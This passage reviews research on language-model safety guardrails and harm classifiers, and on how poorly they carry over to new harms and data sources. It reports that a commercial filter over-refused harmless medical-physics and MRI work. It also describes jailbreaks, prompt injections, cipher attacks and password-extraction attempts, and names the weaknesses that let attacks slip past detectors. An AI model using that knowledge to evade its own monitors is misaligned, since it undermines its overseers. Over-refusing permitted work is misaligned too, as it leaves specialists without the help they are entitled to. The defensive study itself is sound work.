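Premise 5 holds by definition for new inputs from the training source, because the density ratio is 1 and the divergence is 0. Premise 6 then requires only that some classifier does well on that source. With enough data, the argument works on average for these inputs, as long as the comparisons were about harm.

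For a new kind of harm, premise 5 is a claim about where a particular encoder places particular texts. It may well be true, since an encoder's pretraining data probably included text about stalking, and the encoder may therefore place a request to track an ex-partner's phone near known threats. But it may also place the request near harmless questions about finding a lost phone. A low training loss is compatible with both placements, so premise 5 needs other evidence.

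## How the choice of training examples affects new kinds of harm

Developers can't collect examples of a harm nobody has foreseen, but they can choose training examples that make the encoder more likely to place it correctly in its embedding space. Researchers have tried several ways of doing this. Their tests differ widely in how the harms are new, so the scores mean little unless we know what was new in each test.

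### One case in many forms

UniGuard, a guardrail by Pham and colleagues, is designed for new forms of input. Its data starts from 1,000 safety cases in four public datasets of prompts and responses. For each case, a language model that doesn't refuse harmful requests generated conversations, logs of a single agent and logs of several agents working together. About 70% of the resulting 8,482 texts are logs, which average about 1,000 tokens, compared with 53 for prompts.

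Half of the logs are safe and half unsafe, and one case can have both safe and unsafe versions. Two versions of a case with different labels form a negative pair, so the model can't get the comparisons right just by recognising the topic. UniGuard also trains on an ordinary classification loss and a calibration loss, which lowers the model's confidence in one version of a case when the model does badly on the others.

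Pham and colleagues tested UniGuard on three benchmarks: agent logs from another source, agent logs to judge against a stated policy, and conversations to judge against a user's policy. They measured F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged inputs that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful inputs that the classifier flags) as $2PR/(P+R)$. The average F1 rose by 45.12 points over the guardrail they started from. Their ablations show where the gain came from:

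| Training losses | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| None (the original guardrail) | 23.6 |
| Classification | 55.7 |
| Classification and calibration | 48.2 |
| Classification and contrastive | 69.2 |
| All three | 68.7 |

Pham and colleagues report that removing the contrastive loss lowers the score by 20.5 points, from 68.7 to 48.2. This overstates the effect of the contrastive loss, because the calibration loss lowers the score when used without it. When the calibration loss is left out, ordinary training on the new texts adds 32 points and the contrastive loss adds another 13 or 14, so the new data accounts for about 70% of the gain.

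The form of the loss matters little as long as it trains the model to treat the versions of a case similarly. A triplet loss averaged 69.1, and a loss that uses no distances and only rewards similar predictions on all versions of a case averaged 68.4. Pulling all harmful texts towards one prototype and all harmless texts towards another averaged only 49.6, which is worse than classification training alone. Designs that count any two harmful texts as a positive pair, such as Qiu and Li's, may have the same problem.

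The contrastive loss had a clearer effect on the embeddings. On 100 cases kept out of training, a text's nearest neighbour was another version of the same case 43% of the time with the contrastive loss, 18% without it, and 3% for the original guardrail.

Some of UniGuard's F1 gain may come from flagging more inputs rather than ranking them better. On the two benchmarks of agent logs, the original guardrail had F1 scores of 9.8 and 4.3, presumably because it flagged very little. UniGuard scored 66.4 and 64.8, but a classifier that flags every input scores 67 when half of the inputs are harmful. Comparing UniGuard's AUC with the original guardrail's would show whether the ranking improved, because AUC doesn't depend on how many inputs are flagged.

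UniGuard trained on thousands of agent logs, so the "unseen interface" was new only in its log format and policies. Removing the single-agent logs from training lowered scores by 3.2 points on average, but the multi-agent logs remained. No experiment tests the model on agent logs after training it without any. Pham and colleagues make no claim about new domains of harm.

The calibration loss does help with abstaining. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the model decided at least 80% of its development examples and abstained on the rest. On the three benchmarks, the model still decided 73% to 78% of inputs when trained with the calibration loss, but only 34% to 42% when trained without it.

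### Harms that someone has named

A developer who can name a new harm may not need training examples of it. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to filtering prompts for image generators. Some commercial generators blocked prompts that contained a forbidden word, but users could get around this by rephrasing. Latent Guard instead stores embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks any prompt whose embedding is close enough to one of them.

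In training, for example, the concept "murder" is an anchor, "a man gets murdered" is its positive, and "a man gets kissed" is one of its negatives. A language model wrote the harmful prompts and then removed the harm from each while keeping the rest of the wording. The trained layer weights the words of a prompt by their relevance to the concept, so a prompt gets a different embedding for each concept on the list.

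Liu and colleagues trained on 578 concepts and kept another 145 for testing. When the prompt contained the concept itself, the AUC was 0.985 for training concepts and 0.944 for new ones. When the prompt contained a synonym, the AUC was 0.91 for both. The image generator's text encoder, without this training, scored between 0.59 and 0.73 on the same tests.

However, the new concepts were on the forbidden list during the test. Some were also close to training concepts. For example, "shoot" was new, but the training concepts included "physical abuse". Liu and colleagues then tried shorter lists on a separate dataset of unsafe prompts. Accuracy was 79% with all the training concepts on the list, 60% with half of them and 55% with a tenth. Latent Guard can thus recognise a new harm once someone adds its name to the list, but the concepts already there give little protection against missing ones.

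The same paper has some of the clearest evidence on negatives. Without harmless prompts in the contrastive loss, the AUC for training concepts fell only from 0.985 to 0.922 when the prompt contained the concept's name, but from 0.914 to 0.607 when it contained a synonym. The encoder had apparently learned little more than how to match words. But the experiment removed all the harmless prompts, not just the ones that closely resembled a harmful prompt, so it shows that an encoder needs harmless negatives but not how much the close resemblance adds.

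Later guardrails replaced the list of concepts with written questions or whole policies. A question can distinguish a news report about murder from a request for instructions, while a single word such as "murder" covers both.

### Near misses

Shieldstral, a guardrail from Mistral, reads a text with a question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and answers yes or no. Its score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Part of its training data consists of comparisons much like triplets with hard negatives, although the model does not compare embeddings.

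In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) made this data by giving a language model a harmless text, a target category of harm and a similar category to avoid. The model rewrote the text so that it fell into the target category only, and wrote one question about each category. In one example, the rewritten text encourages someone to set fire to a house while people sleep. The right answer is "yes" to the question about violence and "no" to the question about the similar category. A model that has only learned to detect harm in general gets the second answer wrong. In triplet terms, the text is the anchor, the matching question is the positive and the other question is the negative.

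This produced 4.4 million examples, which Calvi and colleagues added to 45.2 million from public text datasets and 4.5 million with images. They measured the effect on a validation set with its own categories. The false alarm rates below are estimates from the accuracy, precision and recall in the paper:

| Training | Recall | False alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public data | 46% | under 10% | 61.1 |
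| Public and generated data | 95% | about 50% | 84.4 |
| Blend of models | 86% | about 13% | 88.7 |

The generated data raised F1 by 23.3 points, but mostly by making the model answer "yes" far more often. The model before safety training never answered "yes" and was right 37.8% of the time, so "yes" was correct for the other 62.2%, and always answering "yes" would have scored an F1 of 76.7. The blend averages the weights of the two trained models and a general chat model. It has nearly twice the recall of the public-data model with a small increase in false alarms, which is better evidence that the generated examples improved the ranking, at least on this validation set. But the same language models wrote the validation set and the training data, so Shieldstral may partly have learned their style.

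For the final test, Calvi and colleagues used other language models and other starting texts. Each question came with a matching text and a text from a neighbouring category. Shieldstral scored an F1 of 91.3. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which is nearly seven times larger and reasons before it answers, scored 94.1.

The test categories differed from the training categories mainly in their boundaries. None of the 52 narrow categories matches a training category exactly, but 10 of the 12 broad ones have a rough counterpart. For example, "WMDs" in the test corresponds to "Indiscriminate Weapons" in training. Training had two privacy categories, while the test divided the same area into disclosure of personal data, doxxing, trade secrets and identity theft. The 45 million public examples may also cover the two broad categories without a counterpart. The test is therefore good evidence about new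 policies for familiar harms, but weak evidence about harms that were absent from training.

Recognising harm and following a policy are separate abilities, so a good score on one doesn't imply a good score on the other. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) found this for guardrails that judge images. Larger models adapted better when the policy changed, but size alone did not solve the problem.

### Harmless examples only

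All of these designs need someone to describe harm or give examples of it. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) instead train only on harmless prompts and flag any prompt unlike them. This would cover every new kind of harm if harmful requests always looked unusual.

Their detector, T3, stores harmless prompts and draws a ball around each one that just reaches its $k$-th nearest stored neighbour. It also draws a ball around each new input that reaches the $k$-th nearest of the other inputs in the test batch. Four statistics describe how the balls overlap (two of them share their names, but not their meanings, with the components of F1):

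- Precision is 1 if the new input lies inside the ball of any stored prompt, and 0 otherwise.
- Density is the number of stored prompts' balls that contain the new input, divided by $k$ times the number of stored prompts.
- Recall is the share of stored prompts that lie inside the new input's ball.
- Coverage is 1 if at least one stored prompt lies inside the new input's ball, and 0 otherwise.

T3 computes these with three encoders, which gives twelve numbers per input. It then fits a standard model to the twelve numbers for harmless prompts and flags inputs that have low probability under that model.

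Suppose $k=1$ and the stored prompts lie at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, so their balls have radii 1, 1 and 2. A new input at 4 is inside only the ball around 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 1/3. If the only other input in the batch lies at 10, the new input's ball has radius 6 and contains every stored prompt, so recall and coverage are both 1. If the other input lies at 4.5 instead, the radius is 0.5 and the ball contains no stored prompt, so both are 0. The other inputs in a batch can therefore determine whether an input looks typical or strange on recall and coverage.

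T3 depends heavily on the other test inputs in the batch. The paper's main error rate was 1% to 2% with all four statistics, but 20% to 35% with only precision and density, which ignore those inputs. A guardrail that checks messages one at a time would need a substitute for the batch, such as a fixed set of recent inputs.

The error rate itself needs a correction. Ganguly and colleagues define it as the share of safe prompts flagged when the threshold catches 95% of harmful ones, but their figures fit the reverse. On OR-Bench, which has 1,500 harmless and 600 harmful test prompts, one version of T3 has a rate of 22.17%. That is 133 out of 600, and no whole number out of 1,500 gives it. On a set of 46 jailbreaks the rate is 4.35%, or 2 out of 46. The figures therefore appear to be miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%, and the table treats them that way. It covers both versions of T3, which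 differ in the model they fit to the statistics:

| Source of the harmful inputs | AUC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.99 | 2–3% |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
| BeaverTails (harmful prompts) | 0.61–0.73 | 78–88% |
| XSTest (prompts close to harmless ones) | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

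The harmless inputs in all five rows come from general collections of instructions for chatbots. OffensEval's harmful inputs are social media posts, so a detector could do very well on it just by telling posts from instructions. XSTest's harmful prompts are short, ordinary questions, and T3 is not far above chance on that dataset. DuoGuard, a guardrail trained on harmful examples, has an AUC of 0.84 on XSTest and 0.85 on BeaverTails. The premise that harmful requests look unusual therefore fails for many plainly worded ones.

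Ganguly and colleagues also tested T3 on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, where it reached an AUC of 0.98. They conclude that it can catch attacks designed to resemble harmless queries. But there were only 46 such requests, all from one attack method, and the harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so T3 may have detected the method's phrasing rather than harmful intent. Testing it on harmless questions in the same student style would show whether it did. In another experiment, T3 had to separate replies that people preferred from ones they rejected, and no method tested, including T3, did much better than chance. Ganguly and colleagues accept that their approach fails when harmful and harmless texts overlap.

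The opposite error, flagging a harmless input because it is unusual, gets little testing. In the experiment with WildGuardMix, prompts written in the style of an attack count as harmful even if they are labelled harmless, so flagging them improves the score. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that chatbots tend to refuse, and T3 reached an AUC of 0.91 to 0.93 on it, but after training on 3,500 prompts of the same kind, which made them typical. This suggests training on unusual harmless requests, which a developer can collect more easily than unforeseen harmful ones. With 500 harmless examples, one version of T3 already had a high AUC on most benchmarks.

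Specialists often send unusual but harmless requests. The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* describes complaints about the filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A medical physicist called the model unusable because his work so often involves the word "nuclear", and other users said the filter treated MRI scan analysis as bioterrorism. A detector of unusual inputs trained on everyday requests would be prone to the same mistakes, although Claude's filter is not a detector of this kind.

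### When unfamiliar inputs are detectable at all

More harmless data can't fully solve the problem of overlap. Suppose text A makes up 20% of harmless inputs, and half of all later inputs are of a new, harmful kind. There are two possibilities:

- The new inputs never include text A. Flagging A then adds 10 percentage points to the error rate.
- The new inputs all consist of text A, like the poisoner's question that matches a parent's word for word. Accepting A then gives an error rate of 50%, while flagging it gives 10%.

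The harmless training data is the same in both cases, so the detector treats A the same way in both. If it flags A, its error rate is 10 points above the best possible in the first case. If it accepts A, its error rate is 40 points above the best possible in the second. More training data does not reduce either gap.

In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) turned this kind of argument into general theorems. They prove that when familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no learner that sees only familiar data is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible error rate whatever the unfamiliar data turns out to be. Even without overlap, many common classes of classifier lack this guarantee, because a finite sample leaves the boundary of the familiar region uncertain and the unfamiliar inputs may lie just beyond it.

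Their positive results need further assumptions, such as a finite set of possible inputs or a limited set of possible distributions. A central condition is that a single classifier must be close to optimal for every kind of unfamiliar data that could appear after training on the same data. No classifier meets this condition in the example with text A. The theorems don't imply that detectors such as T3 fail in practice, but these detectors can succeed only if harmful inputs lie away from harmless ones, which can't be determined from harmless examples alone.

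### A few examples of the new harm

Once a new harm has appeared, a developer can label a few examples of it, but how the classifier uses them matters. In the two-dimensional worked example, the classifier passed a new harmful text as harmless. If the developer labels that text and averages it with the two known harmful texts into a single prototype, the classifier still makes the same mistake, because the new text has a cosine similarity of only 0.22 to the prototype but 0.8 to the harmless text. If the new text becomes a prototype of its own, the classifier recognises it and close variants of it.

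The first few examples bring most of the benefit. Suppose two random requests of the new kind have an average cosine similarity of 0.5. A prototype averaged from $k$ of them then has a typical similarity to another such request of about

$$\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{0.5+0.5/k}}$$

The calculated value is 0.50 for one example, 0.65 for five and 0.69 for 25, and it can never exceed 0.71. Going from one example to five therefore gives about 70% of the possible improvement. The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn independently from the new kind of harm, so five reports of the same incident would help little more than one.

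Experiments with images gave similar results. Milbich and colleagues measured how far test images lie from training images and built a benchmark, ooDML, from train–test splits of increasing difficulty. Encoders generally ranked images less well as the distance grew, but adapting them with a few labelled examples of the new classes consistently improved the ranking. However, these were classes of objects, and a kind of harm is often less visually or verbally uniform than a model of car, so its first examples may represent it less well.

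Extra training examples can improve a guardrail's performance on one benchmark while barely changing it on others. When Pham and colleagues added training texts built from one benchmark's policies, F1 on that benchmark rose from 64.8 to 70.3, but it rose by less than half a point on the other two.

*LiSA* (2026) describes a way to learn from even sparser information, the individual mistakes that users report. The system leaves the guardrail unchanged and turns each reported mistake into a rule in a separate memory. Overly broad rules would cause new errors, so LiSA applies a rule widely only when there is enough evidence for it, and uses narrower rules where similar inputs have different labels. If no rule fits an input, the original guardrail classifies it. Relying on user reports is a weakness for safety because people whose harmless requests get blocked have a reason to complain, but people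 who get help with harmful requests do not.

Of the designs in the table, only training on harmless examples can catch a new kind of harm before anyone has described it or noticed a case of it. This design fails when the harmful input looks ordinary.

| Training examples | What the developer needs | Novelty it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one case (UniGuard) | Labelled cases and a model to rewrite them | New formats for kinds of input seen in training | Entirely new forms and new kinds of harm |
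| Named concepts (Latent Guard) | The name of each harm | New wording, and new harms once they are on the list | Harms that nobody has named |
| Near misses (Shieldstral) | A written question, and similar categories for training | New policies that divide familiar harms differently | Harms unlike any in training |
| Harmless examples only (T3) | A broad sample of harmless use | Harmful inputs that look unusual | Harmful inputs that look ordinary, and unusual harmless ones |
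| A few examples of the new harm | Someone who finds and labels the first cases | A new kind of harm after it has appeared | The cases that came before, and variants unlike the first ones |

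## Tests on data from new sources

The most direct way to test whether a learned ranking carries over is to train a classifier on one dataset and run it on another. Qiu and Li did this with JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), a prototype classifier whose encoder they trained with the CoSENT ranking loss. After training on the prompt dataset WildGuardMix, JDPI ranked new inputs from the same dataset with an AUC of 0.986. Over twelve transfers between datasets, its AUC averaged 0.769. JDPI therefore put 1.4% of harmful–harmless pairs in the wrong order on WildGuardMix and an average of 23% across the transfers.

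### From one dataset to another

WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak contain single prompts, many of them written as jailbreaks. BeaverTailsQA contains questions with a chatbot's answers, and TomGibbs contains jailbreaks that hide words behind a cipher. For each dataset, Qiu and Li trained an encoder, computed prototypes and chose a threshold, then applied all three unchanged to the other datasets. The table gives JDPI's AUC:

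| Trained on | WildGuardMix | WildJailbreak | BeaverTailsQA | TomGibbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | 0.986 | 0.980 | 0.744 | 0.831 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.969 | 0.990 | 0.635 | 0.778 |
| BeaverTailsQA | 0.814 | 0.728 | 0.877 | 0.723 |
| TomGibbs | 0.714 | 0.654 | 0.666 | 0.964 |

The two best transfers, 0.980 and 0.969, are between the two datasets that share prompts. Without them, the best transfer is 0.831 and the average falls to 0.728. The worst is from WildJailbreak to BeaverTailsQA, where JDPI put more than a third of the pairs in the wrong order.

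BeaverTailsQA labels each answer in the context of its question, so one question can appear with both labels. An encoder trained on prompts has learned only about requests. Kadadekar found that the prompt alone partly predicts whether a response is safe, so the 0.744 from WildGuardMix may reflect only the topic.

The threshold carried over even less well than the ranking. On its own training source, JDPI missed 11% of harmful inputs and flagged 9% of harmless ones, averaged over the four datasets. On new sources, it missed 26% and flagged 33%. The version trained on BeaverTailsQA had almost the same AUC on WildJailbreak and TomGibbs, but its threshold was too high for WildJailbreak, where it missed 58% of the harmful inputs. The threshold was too low for TomGibbs, where it missed about 10% of the harmful inputs but flagged 64% of the harmless ones.

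Qiu and Li also ran Llama Guard 3 on the four datasets and report that JDPI's AUC was 0.17 to 0.31 higher, but JDPI had trained on each dataset and Llama Guard had not. On the ten transfers without known overlap, where JDPI hadn't trained on the test dataset either, its AUC was higher by an average of only 0.04.

Prototypes had a small advantage over a linear classifier on the same embeddings. The linear classifier's AUC averaged 0.764 over the twelve transfers, about 0.005 below JDPI's, and Qiu and Li used a single random seed. JDPI's accuracy was 1.59 percentage points higher on average, but the three transfers from TomGibbs account for about nine tenths of that lead. In those three, the linear classifier flagged between 72% and 91% of harmless inputs, so a better threshold might remove most of the difference.

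Because harm takes many forms, Qiu and Li also tried training the encoder to separate subgroups of harmful examples. They sorted these examples into clusters, trained the encoder to tighten each cluster and move different clusters apart, and repeated this up to five times. The clusters became much tighter, but detection got worse, even on new inputs from the training source. JDPI's AUC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on BeaverTailsQA. On both datasets, the harmful class as a whole became less separate from the harmless one. The linear classifier's AUC fell by only about 0.01, probably because it can give less weight to the directions that separate the clusters.

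Qiu and Li's result seems to conflict with Pham and colleagues' experiments, where pulling all harmful texts towards one prototype did worse than keeping cases separate. But Pham and colleagues tested on data from sources not used in training, and each of their groups contained versions of a single case. Qiu and Li used an algorithm to form their clusters and measured the effect only on data from the training source. Together, the two results don't settle how finely a developer should divide the harmful class.

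The extra training barely changed the AUC on TomGibbs, but a related experiment shows that switching to turn-by-turn judging can make a threshold useless. Qiu and Li chose thresholds on complete prompts, then applied them to conversations one turn at a time, blocking a conversation if any turn crossed the threshold. The linear classifier and JDPI before the extra training both flagged every harmless conversation, although they had classified more than 92% of the same test examples correctly as complete prompts. After the extra training, JDPI flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it read only the current turn and 22% when it read the conversation so far.

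### Leaving one source out

Each of these classifiers learned from a single dataset, but developers usually combine many. A held-out-source test measures how well a classifier trained on combined datasets handles data from a new source. Researchers leave one dataset out of training, test on it, and repeat this for each dataset. Ordinary cross-validation mixes the datasets before splitting them, so the classifier trains on other examples from the same sources it is tested on.

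Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, ran both tests on 18 datasets with about 105,000 inputs, merging two of them for the held-out-source test. The inputs include harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a password, ordinary harmless text and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or tool outputs that an agent reads. Fomin's main classifiers are linear and use a language model's activations, the vectors it computes internally while reading the input, instead of contrastive embeddings.

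With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 on held-out sources, which means the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order was 22 times as high on held-out sources. Across four models, the gap between the two AUCs ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.910 on held-out sources, so the larger size didn't help there.

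The AUC of 0.912 comes from pooling the scores of separately trained classifiers, one for each held-out dataset. If those classifiers use different scales, the pooled AUC falls even when each classifier ranks the inputs in its own dataset well. Within single datasets that contain both harmful and harmless inputs, the AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994. The best threshold also varied, from 0.01 to 0.73.

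The results for individual datasets were hard to predict. At the standard threshold of 0.5, the Llama-3.1-8B classifier flagged 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but only 43% of those in HarmBench. It flagged 99% of the injections in InjecAgent, while the classifier built on the smallest Qwen model flagged none.

When Fomin held out either AdvBench or HarmBench, the other, which is similar, was still in the training data. When he held out both, along with the whole category of plain harmful requests, accuracy on that category fell from 71% to 45%. Accuracy on jailbreaks and on prompt injections fell by only about one point when he held out those categories. Of the experiments here, holding out a whole category comes closest to testing a new kind of harm, and it shows that a held-out-source test can be too easy if a similar source remains in training. Also, 10.5% of the inputs had exact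 duplicates in other datasets, and all of these were harmless.

Fomin also tested a prototype rule on the same activations, using a distance that accounts for how the inputs are spread. It classified 76.0% of held-out inputs correctly, compared with 81.8% for the linear classifier. The prototype rule did better on all five purely harmless datasets, but it caught only 34% of the injections in LLMail, a set of emails, while the linear classifier caught 71%. The small lead that prototypes had in Qiu and Li's experiments therefore does not hold in general.

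### The evidence for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to harm. Fomin's collection makes shortcuts easy for a classifier to learn, because six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. The Enron dataset, for example, contains only harmless office emails, so a classifier can label them correctly from their layout alone.

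The datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to identify which dataset an input came from was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. It used features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, only a few dozen of which are active at once. On the raw activations that the main safety classifier uses, the accuracy was 89.1%. The safety classifier could therefore have used an input's dataset as a shortcut, but these results don't show that it did.

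To look for features that it did rely on, Fomin compared each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset $i$ was left out of training:

$$r_j=\min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature with $r_j$ near 1 keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counted features with $r_j$ below 0.5 as shortcuts, which made up 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features for Llama-3.1-8B and 22 of 50 for Gemma-3-27B. The share for Llama is 28% at this cutoff, but 14% at a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% at 0.7.

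However, an unstable weight doesn't prove that a feature is unrelated to harm. Six of the unstable features depended on Mosscap, a dataset of attempts to extract a password. A feature that detects such attempts would lose much of its weight without Mosscap, even though it is a real sign of that attack. When Fomin removed all 14 unstable features, the average AUC within mixed datasets fell only from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features compensated. Fomin therefore does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

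Standard remedies for shortcuts also did little. The table gives the change in performance on held-out sources:

| Remedy | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Training the features so that a second classifier can't identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight | −0.5 to −1.0 |
| Giving each kind of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
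| Balancing harmful and harmless inputs | −0.1 to 0 |
| Removing the 22 unstable features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

(Fomin counts seven remedies, treating the two ways of giving small datasets more weight as separate.) The second remedy, removing the directions that identify datasets, failed. It raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets also help to identify attacks. This would be expected if each dataset covers its own kind of attack, because the features that distinguish the attack would also distinguish the dataset.

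### Harmless requests in harmful wording

Testing a classifier on different inputs gives more direct evidence about what it has learned than inspecting its weights. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested linear classifiers on activations, each trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. On new examples from the same two datasets, the classifiers were right at least 98% of the time. On other harmful datasets, they caught between 0% and 43% of prompts. The worst results came from classifiers trained on ForbiddenQuestions, a set of harmful questions, and Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. With activations from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, such a classifier caught 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench, which consists of harmful instructions. A classifier that had only learned to tell questions from instructions would do about as badly.

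Wang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless prompts in a different style, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. Both versions were harmless, so the wording must have caused most of the false alarms. Rephrasing the harmful originals in the same way would show how many of them the classifiers miss when only the style changes.

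Individual words also affected the classifiers' results. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which include one about killing a Python process. A classifier that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on the original datasets, so a high score on them doesn't require any measure of harm. This doesn't show that the activation classifiers also count words.

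Comparison with Fomin's results suggests that one training source similar to the test data may help more than many dissimilar ones, which could explain why these classifiers did so badly. Both studies used activations from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' classifiers, each trained on a single harmful dataset, caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the dataset. Fomin's classifier trained on 16 sources, none of them AdvBench, and caught 91%. But when Fomin also removed HarmBench from training, the classifier caught 45% of the two datasets combined, close to the better of Wang and colleagues' results.

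### Guardrails on newly written prompts

The classifiers above are small and were trained on known datasets. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten complete guardrails, all of them language models that write a verdict, on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points.

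These drops are hard to compare, because about 62% of the public prompts are harmful and 93% of the new ones are. A guardrail that passes everything would fall from 38% to 7% without getting any worse at recognising harm. Young also reports each guardrail's overall accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts, which is enough to estimate the share of harmful prompts caught in each set. The ranges below depend on how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guardrail got right:

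| Guardrail | Accuracy, public → new | Harmful prompts caught, public → new (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% → 33.8% | 90–91% → 29–36% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% → 24.8% | 21–22% → 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% → 49.7% | 49–51% → 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard's drop is real, while almost all of LlamaGuard's 26-point drop comes from the different mix of prompts. Granite-Guardian, which Young concludes generalises best, had little accuracy to lose, because it caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. In 11% of its responses, it also answered the request instead of classifying it, which a classifier based on distances can't do.

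The new prompts were also labelled using a definition of harm that may differ from the one the guardrails learned. Young's attacks include a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, and a customer's plea to return a purchase late because a grandmother has died. Many operators would want a chatbot to answer the first, and the second doesn't fit most definitions of harm. The labellers agreed closely with one another (a kappa of 0.89), but this doesn't show that their labels match the guardrails' policies.

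### Methods that narrow the gap

Three of the language models behind Wang and colleagues' classifiers correctly classified between 96.5% and 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench when instructed to identify harm. Information about harm was therefore available from the models, but it may not have been easy to find in the activations that the classifiers used.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, add a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign, and take the activation at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction, so it doesn't affect the model's reply. They ran held-out-source tests with 13 datasets and three language models, comparing the malicious inputs of nine datasets with a shared pool of harmless ones. The average AUC rose from 0.898 to 0.936 for Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.032 for Gemma-4-12B,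 and by 0.006 for Qwen3.5-9B, whose AUC was already near 0.94. The AUC improved in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

Asking for a classification of any kind produced most of this gain. Telling the model to answer "A" or "B", without explaining the letters, raised the AUC by 3.6 points for Llama and 2.7 for Gemma. An irrelevant fact about the ocean lowered Llama's AUC by only 0.1 points, though it raised Gemma's by 1.3. Naming the real classes mattered more at a strict threshold. With false alarms held to 1%, naming them raised the share of malicious inputs caught from 31% to 50% for Llama, while the letters lowered it to 22%.

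David and Fomin offer this as a partial answer to *False Sense of Security*. The letters "A" and "B" contain no attack vocabulary, so the instruction can't help by supplying trigger words. They accept that the classifier may still respond to patterns of wording, and they don't claim that it detects harm itself or that they have closed the gap Fomin measured. The Llama classifier still missed half of the malicious inputs at the 1% false alarm rate. On Mosscap, the Qwen classifier had an AUC of 0.90 but caught only 0.5% of attacks at that rate, so a classifier that ranks inputs well can still be useless when false alarms must be rare.

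One of their experiments resembles a prototype classifier. For each source of attacks, they took the direction from the average harmless activation to the average malicious one in the other sources, then ranked the held-out attacks and the harmless pool along it. Adding an instruction raised the AUC for Gemma from 0.74 to about 0.93. It also changed the directions for different sources from nearly perpendicular (an average cosine of 0.18) to nearly parallel (0.90). For Llama and Qwen, the AUC was already 0.93 and 0.96 without an instruction. The harmless inputs came from a shared pool, so only the attacks were new, but the test shows that class averages can rank attacks from a new source well without contrastive training.

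The choice of vectors also matters for models that read images. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) trains detectors on two families of attack and tests them on a third. Detectors that used the internal states of the model under attack did better than classifiers that used general-purpose embeddings. Guardrails with a separate encoder could therefore be at a disadvantage, although the general-purpose encoder in that experiment had no contrastive training on safety data.

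A guardrail can apply new rules by consulting a written policy. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes a system that retrieves policy passages and has language models debate whether an input breaks them. When its developers replaced the safety policy with Wikipedia's rules on vandalism, the system classified edits with 90% accuracy without retraining. The underlying model scored 86% without the debate, so it already had most of this ability. The debate also makes the system slower, because the models write several turns of argument for each input.

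### Why performance drops

Only Qiu and Li tested embeddings from contrastive training on harm labels, so the other results apply to similarity-based classifiers by analogy:

| Study | Classifier | Sources in training | Result on familiar → new sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qiu and Li | Prototypes on contrastive embeddings | One dataset | Average AUC 0.954 → 0.769 |
| Fomin | Linear, on activations | All datasets but one | AUC 0.996 → 0.912 (Llama-3.1-8B) |
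| Wang and colleagues | Linear, on activations | One harmful and one harmless dataset | Accuracy of at least 98% → 0–43% of harmful prompts caught |
| Young | Language models that write a verdict | Each developer's own data | Accuracy 91.0% → 33.8% (largest drop) |

Qiu and Li report a larger drop in performance than Fomin does, but JDPI learned from one dataset at a time, while Fomin's classifiers learned from 16. The larger drop therefore doesn't show that contrastive embeddings carry over less well than activations. A fair comparison would test both methods on the same held-out sources.

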